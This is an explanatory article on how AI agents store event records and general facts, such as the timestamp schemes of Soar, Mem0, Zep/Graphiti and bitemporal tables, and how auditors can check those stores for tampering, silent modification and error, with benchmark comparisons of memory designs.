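# Memory architectures for AI agents and auditing their stored knowledge

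## Event records, general knowledge and three ways a store can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agent memory is the set of records that the program keeps outside the model and reads back later, so that one session's work can affect the next. Many designs separate two kinds of record. An event store holds particular events with their time and source, for example that an invoice from a supplier arrived on 3 March. A fact store holds general statements that the agent treats as true, such as that the supplier gives 30 days to pay. Researchers usually call these episodic and semantic memory, terms taken from psychology. Because the agent acts on what it finds in these stores, someone must be able to audit them by checking whether the entries are intact and whether they should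 be believed.

### Why an agent keeps records outside the model

A language model is stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between calls (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*). On each call, it can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is all it can read at one time. Anything else has to come from a store through retrieval, which selects entries and copies them into the window.

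Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without stored records, it rereads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Keeping the whole history in the context window would help for a while, but the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. Once the history outgrows the window, the program has to summarise it, and later summarise the summaries. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose first week has been summarised at least three times. An instruction from day one never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary and be gone by the third. Du gives no measured rate of loss, but the mechanism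 is plausible because summaries drop what is rarely mentioned, and a prohibition may be mentioned only once.

Du cites one measurement, from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on earlier sessions. An agent with an active memory completed over 80% of tasks, against roughly 45% for a baseline that had only a long context window. The gap presumably depends on the model and on how much history the tasks generate. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a larger window improves recall within a session but does not by itself carry text into the next one.

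Persistence also lets a mistake affect later work. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe a stored preference that silently fills in the default arguments of a tool call, and a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the retrieval step ranks it higher. Cleaning up the current prompt repairs neither, because the fault is in the store. Research has paid less attention to auditing and repairing stored memory than to retrieving it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval, 88 with audit and 27 with rolling back a bad state. These counts are not a census of the field, but the survey's searches deliberately favoured governance topics, so the imbalance is probably not a result of how they searched.

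### Memory for events and memory for facts

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced "episodic" and "semantic" memory as a pair of terms in a 1972 book chapter. He recalled fifteen years later that he had helped to organise a conference in Pittsburgh in March 1971, where three papers on understanding language used the term "semantic memory". He thought this was different from the kind of memory psychologists had studied since the 1880s, so he needed a name for that kind. "Event memory" already had another use, so he chose "episodic" after finding "nonepisodic" in a small philosophy book. He conceded that the distinction was "not at all original".

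In the chapter, episodic memory stores information about dated events and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory is a "mental thesaurus", the organised knowledge of words, their meanings and the rules for using them. Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* traces how Tulving later widened the definition of semantic memory to general knowledge of the world, the sense that agent builders borrowed.

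In his 1972 account, Tulving held that semantic memory contains no record of how its content got there. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say when they learned it. This is normal in a person, but in an agent it is a problem for audits, because the entries have no provenance record showing who or what wrote them, when, and from which source. If a designer copies the human division faithfully, nobody will be able to check the resulting fact store.

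The psychology is also a weak basis for an engineering decision in other ways. Tulving called his distinction "pre-theoretical" and claimed only in later work that the two systems could function independently. He also backed away from his early description of episodic memory as a more or less faithful record, and current research treats remembering as partly reconstruction. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, a later paper on the same distinction, notes that the field came to treat the two as cleanly separate despite these caveats. A software event store should be a faithful record regardless of how human memory works.

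### From Soar to language agents

Soar implemented the distinction in working software well before language models. It is a cognitive architecture, a framework that fixes which memories an agent has and how they operate, but leaves the designer to supply the knowledge. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that Soar's two long-term stores differ in what they hold, how entries are added and how the agent retrieves them. ACT-R, the other leading cognitive architecture, uses a single store for facts and experiences. Laird regards this as the least fundamental difference between the two designs, so the split is optional.

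Soar's stores have very different rules for writing. According to *Episodic Memory*, a chapter of the Soar manual, the architecture records events without the agent deciding to. By default, it takes a snapshot of the agent's top-level working memory whenever the agent issues a new output, and numbers the snapshots in sequence. The agent's commands to this store can only retrieve episodes, which are returned as stored except for one relabelled attribute.

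Unlike the event store, the fact store records nothing automatically. Soar's *Semantic Memory*, the companion chapter, describes a store command that overwrites whatever entry the new structure is linked to. In the manual's example, an entry holds the values do, re and mi, and all three are lost when the agent stores a version that holds only fa. Earlier episodes still contain the values from their time, so an auditor could recover an old fact from the event store even though the fact store keeps no trace of it.

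Language agents inherited the vocabulary through CoALA, a framework proposed by Sumers and colleagues. It gives an agent a working memory for the current decision and three long-term memories: episodic (experience from earlier decisions), semantic (knowledge about the world and the agent itself) and procedural (the model's weights and the agent's code). An agent may add conclusions from its own reasoning to semantic memory. In Reflexion, an early system, a model reflects on a failed attempt and saves its conclusion, for instance that there is no dishwasher in the kitchen. The framework provides little guidance on changing or deleting entries, and Sumers and colleagues called both operations understudied.

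Many language agents distinguish event records from general knowledge but do not enforce the distinction as Soar does. In Soar, a learned rule cannot write to an old episode because no command exists for doing so. In many language agents, as Ding and colleagues point out, events, facts and skills are all text entries in one store, and only a tag tells them apart. Roynard (2026) similarly objects in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that CoALA names the two memories without giving them different update rules, and that the coding agent Claude Code sorts its memories into four types but keeps them all as markdown text under identical rules. He proposes that a fact should be replaced only by a newer fact, with the old value kept and marked as replaced, and should never fade merely because time has passed. His paper is a position piece and some of its support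 comes from forum posts, but anyone can check the observation about tags by looking at how a given system writes to its store.

If the tool that edits facts can also edit an entry tagged "event", the tag does not protect that entry, and the tool may be able to change the tag as well. The architecture diagram will not show this, so an auditor has to find out which code and which people can write to each entry.

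Ding and colleagues say that Soar guaranteed isolation by construction, but this needs some qualification. Soar's boundary restrains the agent but not a person with access to the disk, where both stores can be kept as ordinary SQLite databases that any standard tool can open. The default settings also preserve facts better than evidence. Episodes leave out the structures through which the agent queries and updates its memories, so they don't include the command that overwrote a fact. Reinitialising the system keeps the facts on disk but erases the episodes, unless the user has changed a setting.

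### Tampering, silent modification and error

For example, a purchasing assistant that pays a company's suppliers might log an invoice with 30-day payment terms on 3 March (event E1) and store the fact "30 days". On 12 May, the supplier emails to change the terms to 45 days (event E2), and the assistant updates the fact. E1 is still a correct record of the invoice, but the fact "30 days" became wrong after ten weeks.

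Tampering is deliberate falsification of a store. Suppose someone who wants the supplier to be paid sooner opens the database and changes "45 days" to "10 days". An invoice dated 1 June now falls due on 11 June instead of 16 July. If the intruder changes only the fact, comparing the two stores reveals that it conflicts with E2. If the intruder also rewrites E2, the stores agree and the comparison finds nothing. The false figure could also arrive in a forged email that the assistant logs in the normal way, which is a case of memory poisoning. The event store would then correctly record that the email arrived, even though its contents were false.

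Silent modification is any change, malicious or not, that leaves no record of the old value, who made the change or why. Suppose that on 12 May the assistant overwrites payment terms of "30 days" with the correct new value, "45 days". In August an auditor finds that the assistant paid an invoice of 10 April on 10 May, looks up the terms, reads "45 days" and concludes that the payment went out fifteen days early. The payment was on time under the old terms, but the fact store has no record of those terms.

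Error covers entries that were once true but no longer are, and entries that their evidence never supported. The first kind arises if the assistant logs E2 but never updates the fact, leaving "30 days" in the store after it has become false. The second would arise if the supplier's email had only asked whether 45 days might suit, and the model had stored the new terms as settled during consolidation, the step that turns event records into facts. Lin and colleagues warn that even a summariser authorised to write to the store can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which a user made a claim in one session and the experimenters tested the agent in a fresh one. The claim was sometimes worded more confidently in the stored notes than the user had put it, and editing the notes made the agents rely on it less.

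Tampering depends on intent, silent modification on the trail a change leaves, and error on the evidence, so the three terms overlap. A "10 days" typed straight into the database is all three. Knowing whether an entry has changed does not settle whether it is true, as the possible states of the fact on 13 May show.

| Fact store on 13 May | Changed since 3 March? | True? | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
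| "45 days", with the old value, the author and a link to E2 | Yes | Yes | None |
| "45 days", with no trace of "30 days" | Yes | Yes | Silent modification |
| "30 days" | No | No | Error (out of date) |
| "10 days", from an intruder who left no trace | Yes | No | Tampering, silent modification and error (unsupported) |

Comparing records inside the memory cannot establish that their source was correct. If the invoice of 3 March had contained a misprint, E1 would record it accurately and the fact would follow from E1, but both would mislead. Catching the error would require checking the contract or calling the supplier.

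Two cryptographic tools help detect changes to an entry. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and with a sound procedure nobody can in practice find different data that match it. An auditor who holds the hash of E1 from 3 March can recompute it in August and compare the two to check whether the entry is still what the assistant logged, provided that nobody who could alter the entry could also replace the hash.

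A digital signature is a code that someone computes from data with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those data. It is not evidence that the data are true or that the key holder had good reason to approve them.

Suppose the assistant had hashed and signed the entry "30 days" on 3 March. If it missed the update, the stale entry would still pass the hash and signature checks on 13 May. If it updated the entry correctly, the new value would not match the old hash, and a monitor that treats every mismatch as an attack would flag the correct value.

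## Building an event store and a fact store

A hash check helps only if the entry contains enough to audit. If the purchasing assistant had stored just "30 days" on 3 March, an auditor could confirm in August that nobody had altered the entry and still not know which supplier the figure applied to or where it came from. A builder therefore has to decide what each entry contains before choosing how to protect it.

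### What to keep about each event

Builders differ on how much counts as one event. Du notes that indexing single tool calls or sentences gives precise recall but breaks a chain of reasoning into fragments. Indexing whole sessions keeps the context but makes the relevant line harder to find. Zep, a company that sells a memory service for agents, uses one message, one text or one block of structured data as its unit, which Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues call an episode in *Zep* (2025). For an audit, a sensible unit is whatever arrived or happened as a whole, such as one email, or one tool call together with its result. A program can later link small events into sessions.

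The supplier's email of 12 May (event E2) might look like this in the store:

| Field | Entry for E2 | What an auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence number | 1207 | Notice a gap if someone removes an event |
| Time it happened | 12 May, 09:14 | Place the event in the world |
| Time of recording | 12 May, 09:20 | Spot late or backdated entries |
| Source | Sender's address and receiving mailbox | Judge whether to trust it |
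| Exact content | Full text with headers | Check later claims about the wording |
| Tool call and result | The mail query and the server's raw reply | Compare the agent's account with what the tool returned |
| User and session | Purchasing team, session 88 | See who may read the entry |

A store needs both an observed time and a recorded time for each event because an email can sit unread for days, and an imported archive can be years old. The memory database CortexDB stores both times for events, according to its documentation, *Bi-temporal Model*. Graphiti, the open-source framework that Zep uses to build its graphs, does the same for episodes.

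Tool results are bulky, but they can show that the agent's own account is wrong. Mem0, a memory service, now stores an agent's statements with the same weight as a user's. Its *Platform* migration guide gives the example of an agent that reports having booked a flight for 3 March. The agent's statement doesn't prove that the booking exists, so an auditor would need the airline's reply to the booking call to check.

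The exact text should stay in the store even if the program also writes a summary. A summary takes less work to search and uses less of the context window, but nobody can check it once the original is gone. If E2 survived only as "supplier moved to 45-day terms", an auditor could not tell whether the email announced the change or merely asked about it. Du recommends an external store of raw records for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions. This requires more storage and increases the exposure of sensitive data, since raw emails contain bank details that a summary might have left out.

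An event store should also block edits, but not every product does. DataRobot offers a store whose events have a sequence number, an emitter type and a body, and it documents a call that replaces the body of an existing event. The call can check a timestamp to stop two programs from overwriting each other's changes, but a program can still rewrite an old event.

### Finding an event again

Most stores search by meaning. A model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program embeds the query the same way and returns the entries with the closest lists, which may not be the ones the agent needs. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, not the sentence that most resembles the question.

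Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues of a town with 25 characters, combined similarity with two other measures. Each observation went into a stream with a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding. The retrieval step then ranked entries by a weighted sum:

score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

Suppose that on 20 May a user asks the purchasing assistant when the supplier's latest invoice is due. The figures below are illustrative. Each part runs from 0 to 1, all three weights are 1, and recency halves every 30 days.

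| Event | Age | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1, invoice with 30-day terms | 78 days | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| E2, email changing the terms to 45 days | 8 days | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.23 |
| Supplier's note about its new logo | 1 day | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.38 |

On relevance alone, E1 would come first and the agent would apply out-of-date terms. Giving weight to recency puts E2 first. But if the user asks about the invoice of 10 April, to which the old terms applied, the same weighting can put the wrong email first. This happens because, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out, a timestamp is attached to a memory and does not give the period in which a fact held.

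Mem0 applies the recency idea in an optional setting called Memory Decay, which scales an entry's ranking by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5 to favour recently used memories. An auditor's own searches might therefore change what the agent finds next, so it is safer to search a copy of the store.

Current products combine several kinds of search. Zep searches by embedding and by keyword, follows links in its graph, then reorders the results. In the open-source version of Mem0, only the embedding search supplies candidates. Keyword and name matches can raise a candidate's rank but cannot add new candidates, so a search for an exact invoice number could miss the invoice. Mem0 also returns ten results by default and drops any that score below 0.1. An auditor who wants to see everything in the store should page through the full listing or query the database by date.

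### Grouping events into scenes

Some recent designs search for whole episodes of activity, because a single message often makes little sense alone. *CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a scene from drama. It takes each message with its immediate neighbours and adds it to an existing scene if at least two of time, place and topic match closely enough. Otherwise it starts a new scene. It then writes a summary of each scene and gives every person a profile that lists their scenes in order, marking whether the person spoke or was only mentioned. A separate graph holds general knowledge.

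In the CAST paper's example, Caroline reports that Gina's team won first place with a piece called "Finding Freedom". Later messages mention only that Gina likes contemporary dance. A search by meaning tends to return those later messages, but the scene in Gina's profile leads back to the message that names the piece. CAST scored better than the memory products it was compared with on most question sets, but those tests measured answers, not whether an auditor could rely on the scenes.

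The two-out-of-three rule could group business records that should stay separate. Ma and colleagues define a scene as close in time, place and topic, but their algorithm accepts any two of these. E1 and E2 arrived ten weeks apart in the same mailbox and both concern payment terms, so the program could put them in one scene and summarise the 30-day and 45-day terms together. Scenes keep links to their messages, so an auditor could still separate the two. The retrieval step moves a result up the list if both the graph search and the scene search found it, but never adds one that only the scene search found.

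TReMu groups events by date instead. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, reports that TReMu works out the calendar date behind phrases such as "last Friday", files summaries under those dates, and has the agent write Python code for the date arithmetic. A date calculated in code is easier to audit than one a model works out in prose, because someone can rerun the code.

### Text profiles and searchable records

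A fact store can be as simple as a short, running text profile that the program puts in the context window on every call. MemGPT, a 2023 system by Packer and colleagues, combines such text with storage outside the window. Du describes the context window as MemGPT's main memory, backed by a searchable recall database and an archive indexed by embeddings. The model manages these through tool calls, including one that appends to the core memory in the window and one that searches the archive.

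A person can read a profile in a minute, and nothing in it depends on retrieval. But the update of 12 May erases the old figure unless the program saves a dated copy of every version. The model may also alter neighbouring lines while editing.

Separate text records, each with its own embedding, scale better because the program fetches only the few it needs. Mem0 began with this form. In the design that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described, a model read each new pair of messages alongside a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, and extracted candidate facts. For each candidate, the program fetched the ten most similar memories and the model chose one of four operations:

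- ADD created a memory if no equivalent existed.
- UPDATE added complementary information to an existing memory.
- DELETE removed a memory that the new information contradicted.
- NOOP changed nothing.

When the 12 May email arrived, the model should have deleted "30 days". A graph version of the same system marked outdated relations as invalid instead of removing them.

Mem0 dropped UPDATE and DELETE from extraction in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwrites sometimes erased key information and that deletions removed facts that mattered later. In both the hosted service and the open-source library, a single model call now extracts facts and only adds them. Callers can still delete memories through the API. An auditor should ask which algorithm wrote the entries, because memories from before the change stay as the old algorithm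 left them, and customers with a specific need for the old extraction can contact support.

The new method never gives a fact an end date, so retrieval has to resolve contradictions. "30 days" and "45 days" both stay in the store, and the ranking is supposed to put the current one first. Mem0 uses time signals in that ranking but doesn't return them, so the old record reaches the agent without an end date. This loses less information than the old design, but any search can pick the wrong record.

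Mem0's hosted service also accepts questions about the past, and the *Temporal Reasoning* page lists phrases such as "as of March 2025" among the supported queries. Mem0 explains elsewhere that the service ranks memories higher when their event dates match. A caller can also set a reference date, which the search treats as today. Mem0 does not describe either feature as hiding memories added after the date in question. An auditor who wants to know what the store contained on 1 April should list the memories and select those with a creation date up to then. Callers can give imported memories a past timestamp, so importing a test record first will show which date appears as its creation date.

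Mem0's hosted service has a change log for memories that the old algorithm changed. According to Mem0's documentation, each entry records the old text, the new text, the type of operation, the time and the conversation that prompted the change. This preserves much of the information that is lost when a memory is changed silently. However, looking up the log requires the memory's identifier, which an auditor may not have if the memory no longer appears in the listing.

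### A graph with two timelines

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. In Zep's *Context Graph overview*, Kendra and Adidas shoes are nodes, and "loves" is the edge that connects them. Graphiti builds its graph from episodes, such as messages. A model reads each message with the four before it and extracts the people and things mentioned. Another model call decides which of them the graph already contains. Graphiti then adds the facts as edges, linked to the episodes they came from.

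Each edge has four timestamps. The fact became true at valid_at and stopped being true at invalid_at. The system recorded the fact at created_at and marked it as superseded at expired_at. *Graph-based Agent Memory* calls the first pair's timeline valid time and the second pair's transaction time. In Zep's example of a marriage, the wedding and divorce dates belong to valid time, and the dates on which Zep recorded each event belong to transaction time.

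When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related edges. If the model finds a contradiction over an overlapping period, Graphiti keeps the old edge but closes it by setting its invalid_at to the new edge's valid_at and its expired_at to the current time. According to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026), Graphiti also records which episodes caused the change, so an auditor can find the reason for it as well as its date.

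The timelines separate when news arrives late. Suppose the email of 12 May had announced that the new terms applied from 20 March. Graphiti would then hold these two edges:

| Fact | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier gives 30 days | 3 March | 20 March | 3 March | 12 May |
| Supplier gives 45 days | 20 March | none | 12 May | none |

To find what the store held on 1 April, an auditor selects the edges that Graphiti had created but not yet expired by that date, and gets 30 days. To find which terms applied on 1 April, the auditor filters by valid_at and invalid_at instead, and gets 45 days. If the assistant used 30-day terms in April, it followed its records, but those records were wrong.

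Combining the two filters for 1 April returns nothing, which could mislead an auditor. The 45-day edge did not exist yet, and on 12 May Graphiti gave the 30-day edge an end date of 20 March. Graphiti changes the end date on the existing edge, so these four fields do not preserve any earlier one. The auditor has to filter on created_at and expired_at alone.

The world dates are also less certain than the system dates. Zep explains that it prompts a model to extract them from the episode, using a reference time to interpret phrases such as "2 years ago". The extraction rules can also change. In July 2026, Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* announced that plans would count as valid from when someone stated them, and that soft deadlines would no longer end a fact's validity. Identical emails processed before and after the change could therefore produce different dates.

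A fact that is no longer true can still have an empty expired_at. Graphiti's documentation gives the example of a fact, added in 2025, that Kamala Harris was California's attorney general from 2011 to 2017. Its invalid_at is in 2017, but its expired_at is empty because nothing has superseded the record.

Graphiti also does not treat entity nodes this way. They have only a creation time, and their summaries change as new information arrives. Zep's search can return these summaries to the agent together with the facts. If the supplier's summary mentioned 30-day terms in April and 45-day terms in June, the edges would show the change but the node might not. An auditor who needs the earlier summary can look for a backup or a log of what the agent retrieved.

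Zep's hosted service now lets callers filter facts on all four timestamps, so the objection in *Beyond Dialogue Time* (January 2026) that Zep stores time but ignores it during retrieval is no longer accurate for that service. One of its calls also recognises date phrases and restricts results to the matching period. However, Zep says it runs a normal search when it is not confident that the phrase was meant as a limit, so an audit should use the explicit filters.

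### Relational tables

A relational database stores facts in tables with fixed columns, so a program can retrieve exactly the suppliers with payment terms over 30 days. Someone has to design the columns in advance, and facts that don't fit any column, such as a clerk's preference for phone calls, must be stored elsewhere. Du reports that production systems usually combine several forms of storage.

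A table with one row per supplier loses the old terms on 12 May just as a profile does. To keep them, the table needs start and end dates for both timelines, and the program must add rows instead of changing the facts in existing ones. The backdated email would leave three rows:

| Terms | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 3 March | open | 3 March | 12 May |
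| 30 days | 3 March | 20 March | 12 May | open |
| 45 days | 20 March | open | 12 May | open |

The first row preserves what the agent had recorded before the email, including that the 30-day terms had no known end. Applying both filters now gives 30 days for 1 April. *Time and Space* cites a graph store by Niksarli and Baheti (2026) that includes the start of each interval and excludes its end. Under that rule, the 30-day terms end and the 45-day terms begin on 20 March without overlapping. However, every correction adds rows, and a program that omits one of the filters will read an outdated row.

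### What did the agent believe on 1 April?

With the ordinary version of the 12 May email, which changed the terms from that day, the stores compare as follows.

| Form of fact store | Contents after 12 May | Can it show the belief of 1 April? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text profile | 45 days | Only with dated copies |
| Text records, Mem0's 2025 method | 45 days | Only through the change log |
| Text records, Mem0's current method | 30 days and 45 days, each with a creation date | Yes, if nobody has deleted the old record |
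| Graphiti | Both facts, the older one closed | Yes for facts, not reliably for node summaries |
| Table with one row per supplier | 45 days | No |
| Table with both timelines | Both facts, with all earlier versions | Yes |

If the fact store lacks the answer, an auditor can extract the facts again from the events up to 1 April in the event store. The facts a model extracts today may differ from those the agent stored at the time.

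"Believed" here means that the fact was in the store. Whether the fact was also in the agent's context window when it made a payment depends on what the retrieval step returned. The model may also have relied on knowledge in its weights, which neither store records. A builder can track retrieval with little extra work by logging the identifiers and exact text of the entries placed in the context window at each step. Without that log, an auditor can show that "30 days" was in the store on 1 April, but not that it was in the agent's context window.

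### Permissions and separation between users

Each part of the program should have only the access it needs. The agent's account can add and read events, but not edit or delete them. The consolidation step can read events and add facts, but it can close an old fact only through a fixed procedure that preserves the old value. Only a separate administrator account can delete data, and each use of that account is logged. The database should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt does not stop a tool call that the database would accept.

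The store should also limit who can read each entry. Ding and colleagues distinguish an entry's scope (which users, tasks or groups may use it) from its authority (what allows it to influence an action). For example, everyone on the purchasing team might be allowed to read the supplier's terms, while only the finance manager's messages can change them. A store that records the user but not the authority would let any colleague's remark alter a payment date.

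Mem0 separates users' memories with a filter. In its examples, the application identifies itself with a single key and passes a user ID with each search. If a bug supplies the wrong ID, the search could return another person's memories. Zep gives each user a graph and offers shared graphs for information that doesn't belong to a single user. The application must name a user or a graph in each search. Zep lists access rules and isolation between customers among the features of its hosted service, and describes Graphiti as only the part that builds the graph. A company that runs Graphiti itself should plan to build those controls.

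It is easy to overlook that derived facts can reveal private information. Suppose a manager tells the assistant in private that the supplier is close to bankruptcy, and the consolidation step adds "request shorter credit terms" to a shared graph. Colleagues who cannot read the message can now infer its content. A cautious default is to restrict each derived fact to people who may read all of its source events, and to require a person's approval before the program shares it more widely.

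## Choosing between two stores, one store and the full history

A builder who has an event store still has to decide what the agent reads from it. The program can copy the whole history into the context window on every call. It can retrieve relevant items from one store, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Or it can combine the latest events, word for word, with a profile that a model has condensed from all earlier events.

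A search can return an outdated entry, and a profile can lose the old value, as with the purchasing assistant's payment terms. The full history contains both values, but they are mixed in with thousands of other messages.

### Ten recent messages and a profile

*Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (Milosevic, 2026) tested the combined design for assistants that help scientists over months of work. The program keeps the ten most recent messages and a text profile, and the answering model reads both. After each reply, a cheaper model reads the ten messages, the current profile and the latest exchange, then writes a replacement profile. It is instructed to keep the newer value if two conflict. In the tests, however, it rewrote the profile only once every ten messages to save computation.

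Milosevic simulated conversations about biomedical research and compared this design with putting the full history in GPT-4o's context window. The last column shows the number of tokens, which are the words and word pieces that models process.

| Messages | Full history | Ten messages and profile | Tokens for ten messages and profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75% | 85% | 414 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 3,128 |
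| 4,000 | 40% | 70% | 12,162 |
| 7,500 | 50% | 80% | 22,775 |
| 10,000 | Crashed | 85% | 30,096 |
| 15,000 | Crashed | 70% | 45,434 |

The profile grew by about 3 tokens per message. At 15,000 messages, the model read 45,434 tokens, 62% below the 120,000-token cap that Milosevic set for the full history.

Milosevic estimates that a conversation of 1,000 messages costs $8.80 with the combined design and $50 with the full history. The estimate for the combined design rises to $806 for 10,000 messages and $1,815 for 15,000. These totals look too high for both designs, because they match a calculation that bills every message at the conversation's final length, although early messages cost much less. Billing each message at the length the conversation had reached when it was sent would roughly halve the totals and leave the ratio between the designs about the same. The estimate also leaves out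 the discount that providers give for text they have recently processed, which would mainly lower the cost of the full history.

A second test compared the combined design with plain retrieval, which searched the conversation and gave the model the five closest passages. Milosevic asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 120 questions each under each design, for 1,440 queries in all. The ranges run from the worst model to the best.

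| Question type | Ten messages and profile | Plain retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent state ("What is the current significance threshold?") | 65–90% | 0–10% |
| Historical facts ("What was the initial hypothesis?") | 25–40% | 60–85% |
| Long-term facts | 30–50% | 75–85% |
| Contradictory updates | 10–30% | 0–5% |
| Order of events | 20–25% | 0–5% |
| Several facts combined | 19–55% | 0–10% |
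| All questions | 31–48% | 23–33% |

All six models showed the same pattern, so it probably comes from the designs and the questions. Milosevic proposes sending each question to whichever design suits it. A simpler option is to add the last ten messages to what plain retrieval returns. The test did not include this option, but another of his experiments suggests it would help. On 30 questions that depended on what a word such as "it" referred to, both designs that kept recent messages in the window scored 100%, while search alone scored 46.7%.

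### How much the comparison supports

The accuracy figure for each conversation length comes from only 20 questions, four on each of five conversations, and the 95% intervals range from about ±17 to ±24 points. At 100 messages, 85% against 75% means 17 correct answers against 15. The gap at 4,000 messages (14 against 8) is more convincing, but questions about the same conversation are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals.

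The crash at 10,000 messages is weak evidence about full histories in general. GPT-4o can read 128,000 tokens, and the program was supposed to cut the history to the latest 120,000 before it reached that limit. The safeguard never activated, so the model received too much text and returned an error, and the 0% score reflects this fault in the baseline. In a separate test where the cut worked, GPT-4o found every fact placed near the end of a 50,000-message conversation but lost those in the middle.

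A longer context window would have avoided the crash. Milosevic's cost figures work out to about 20 tokens per message, so 15,000 messages come to about 300,000 tokens, and models with million-token windows already existed. Milosevic expects such models to lose accuracy at 200,000 to 300,000 tokens, but he did not test a full history of that length. The 1,440-query comparison also left out the full history. The conversations were simulated, and real scientists may ask different questions and change their minds in different ways.

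For an auditor, the main weakness is that the design discards its evidence. Each message drops out of the buffer after ten more arrive, and each new profile replaces the last, so nobody can check an older fact in the profile against its source. This is more serious because the rewriting model retained only about 24% of the facts in a separate test. Milosevic recommends keeping logs of the original conversations. They would take little space, since 300,000 tokens of English is a little over a megabyte of text.

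### Better retrieval changes the result

Retrieval can score far higher than 0–10% on current values. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared searching the raw history with six memory systems that first convert it into notes, summaries or extracted facts. The comparison used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens. When the answering model could read 1,000 tokens, the best raw-history search correctly answered 88.9% of the questions about updated facts, and the best memory system answered 79.2%. Search also led on every other question type except questions that the history cannot answer, where the best memory system scored 76.7% and search scored 70.0%.

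Milosevic blames similarity search, which cannot distinguish a current value from an old one unless the passages carry dates, but builders can fix this. The choice of embedding model also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' test on LongMemEval, raw-history search scored 63.2% with a weaker model, just behind the memory system LightMem at 64.0%, and 78.0% with a better one. Anyone judging a vendor's benchmark should therefore check how good the retrieval baseline was.

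*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) reached a similar result with 11 memory systems, three benchmarks and three models. Its baseline put a date on each passage, combined keyword and embedding search, and let the model query again if the first results looked insufficient. The memory systems scored below this baseline in 90 of 99 comparisons. The second query accounts for part of this lead. With the newest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, the baseline scored 90.0% on LongMemEval with up to two queries and 82.0% with one, while two memory systems reached 84.0%.

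The same study supports keeping raw events even in an agent that has a fact store. When He and colleagues searched the original history alongside the memory, accuracy on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8% for SimpleMem, from 73.4% to 76.4% for MemoryOS and from 75.0% to 80.0% for Mem-T. Switching the answering model also changed the scores of many memory systems more than it changed those of plain retrieval. An agent that runs for years will probably change models, so its builder should repeat the tests after each switch.

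Search is much weaker when one change has consequences for other facts. For example, if the supplier's terms move from 30 to 45 days, any due date already stored is wrong, although no email mentions it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, a benchmark of 234 scenarios of this kind. The conversations are roughly 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, short enough to fit in the context window. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full history scored 14.9%, the best search 20.5% and the best existing memory system 19.9%.

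Fan and colleagues' own design, StateMem, reached 36.3%. It marks a replaced fact as superseded and hides it from the answering model, but keeps it in the store for audit. It also flags facts that depended on the old value. Adding the superseded marks to plain extraction raised accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%, the largest gain from any single step. StateMem follows the same logic as the benchmark's traps, and Fan and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which they did not design, StateMem scored about the same as the full history (65.6% against 66.6%).

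### The price and accuracy of the full history

How well the full history works depends heavily on the model. On LongMemEval, it scored 22.2% with a mid-sized model in Zhou and colleagues' test and 84.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna in He and colleagues'. The studies used different judges and settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points.

With a strong model, the full history can score much higher than a store of extracted facts. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) gave GPT-5-mini either the complete conversation or facts that Mem0 had extracted from it. The full history scored 82.4% against 49.0% on LongMemEval, and 92.9% against 57.7% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people. The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, whose questions are about users' habits and preferences, which extraction tends to keep.

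Missing or outdated details explain much of the difference. One user had been a marketing specialist at a startup, but the store recorded only that the user had managed interns there. Another had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still listed two. The study appeared in March 2026, a month before Mem0 changed its extraction method, so the current version may do better.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit also worked out when a fact store pays for itself. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, the cost in dollars of asking N questions is roughly:

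full history = 0.0265 + (N − 1) × 0.0036

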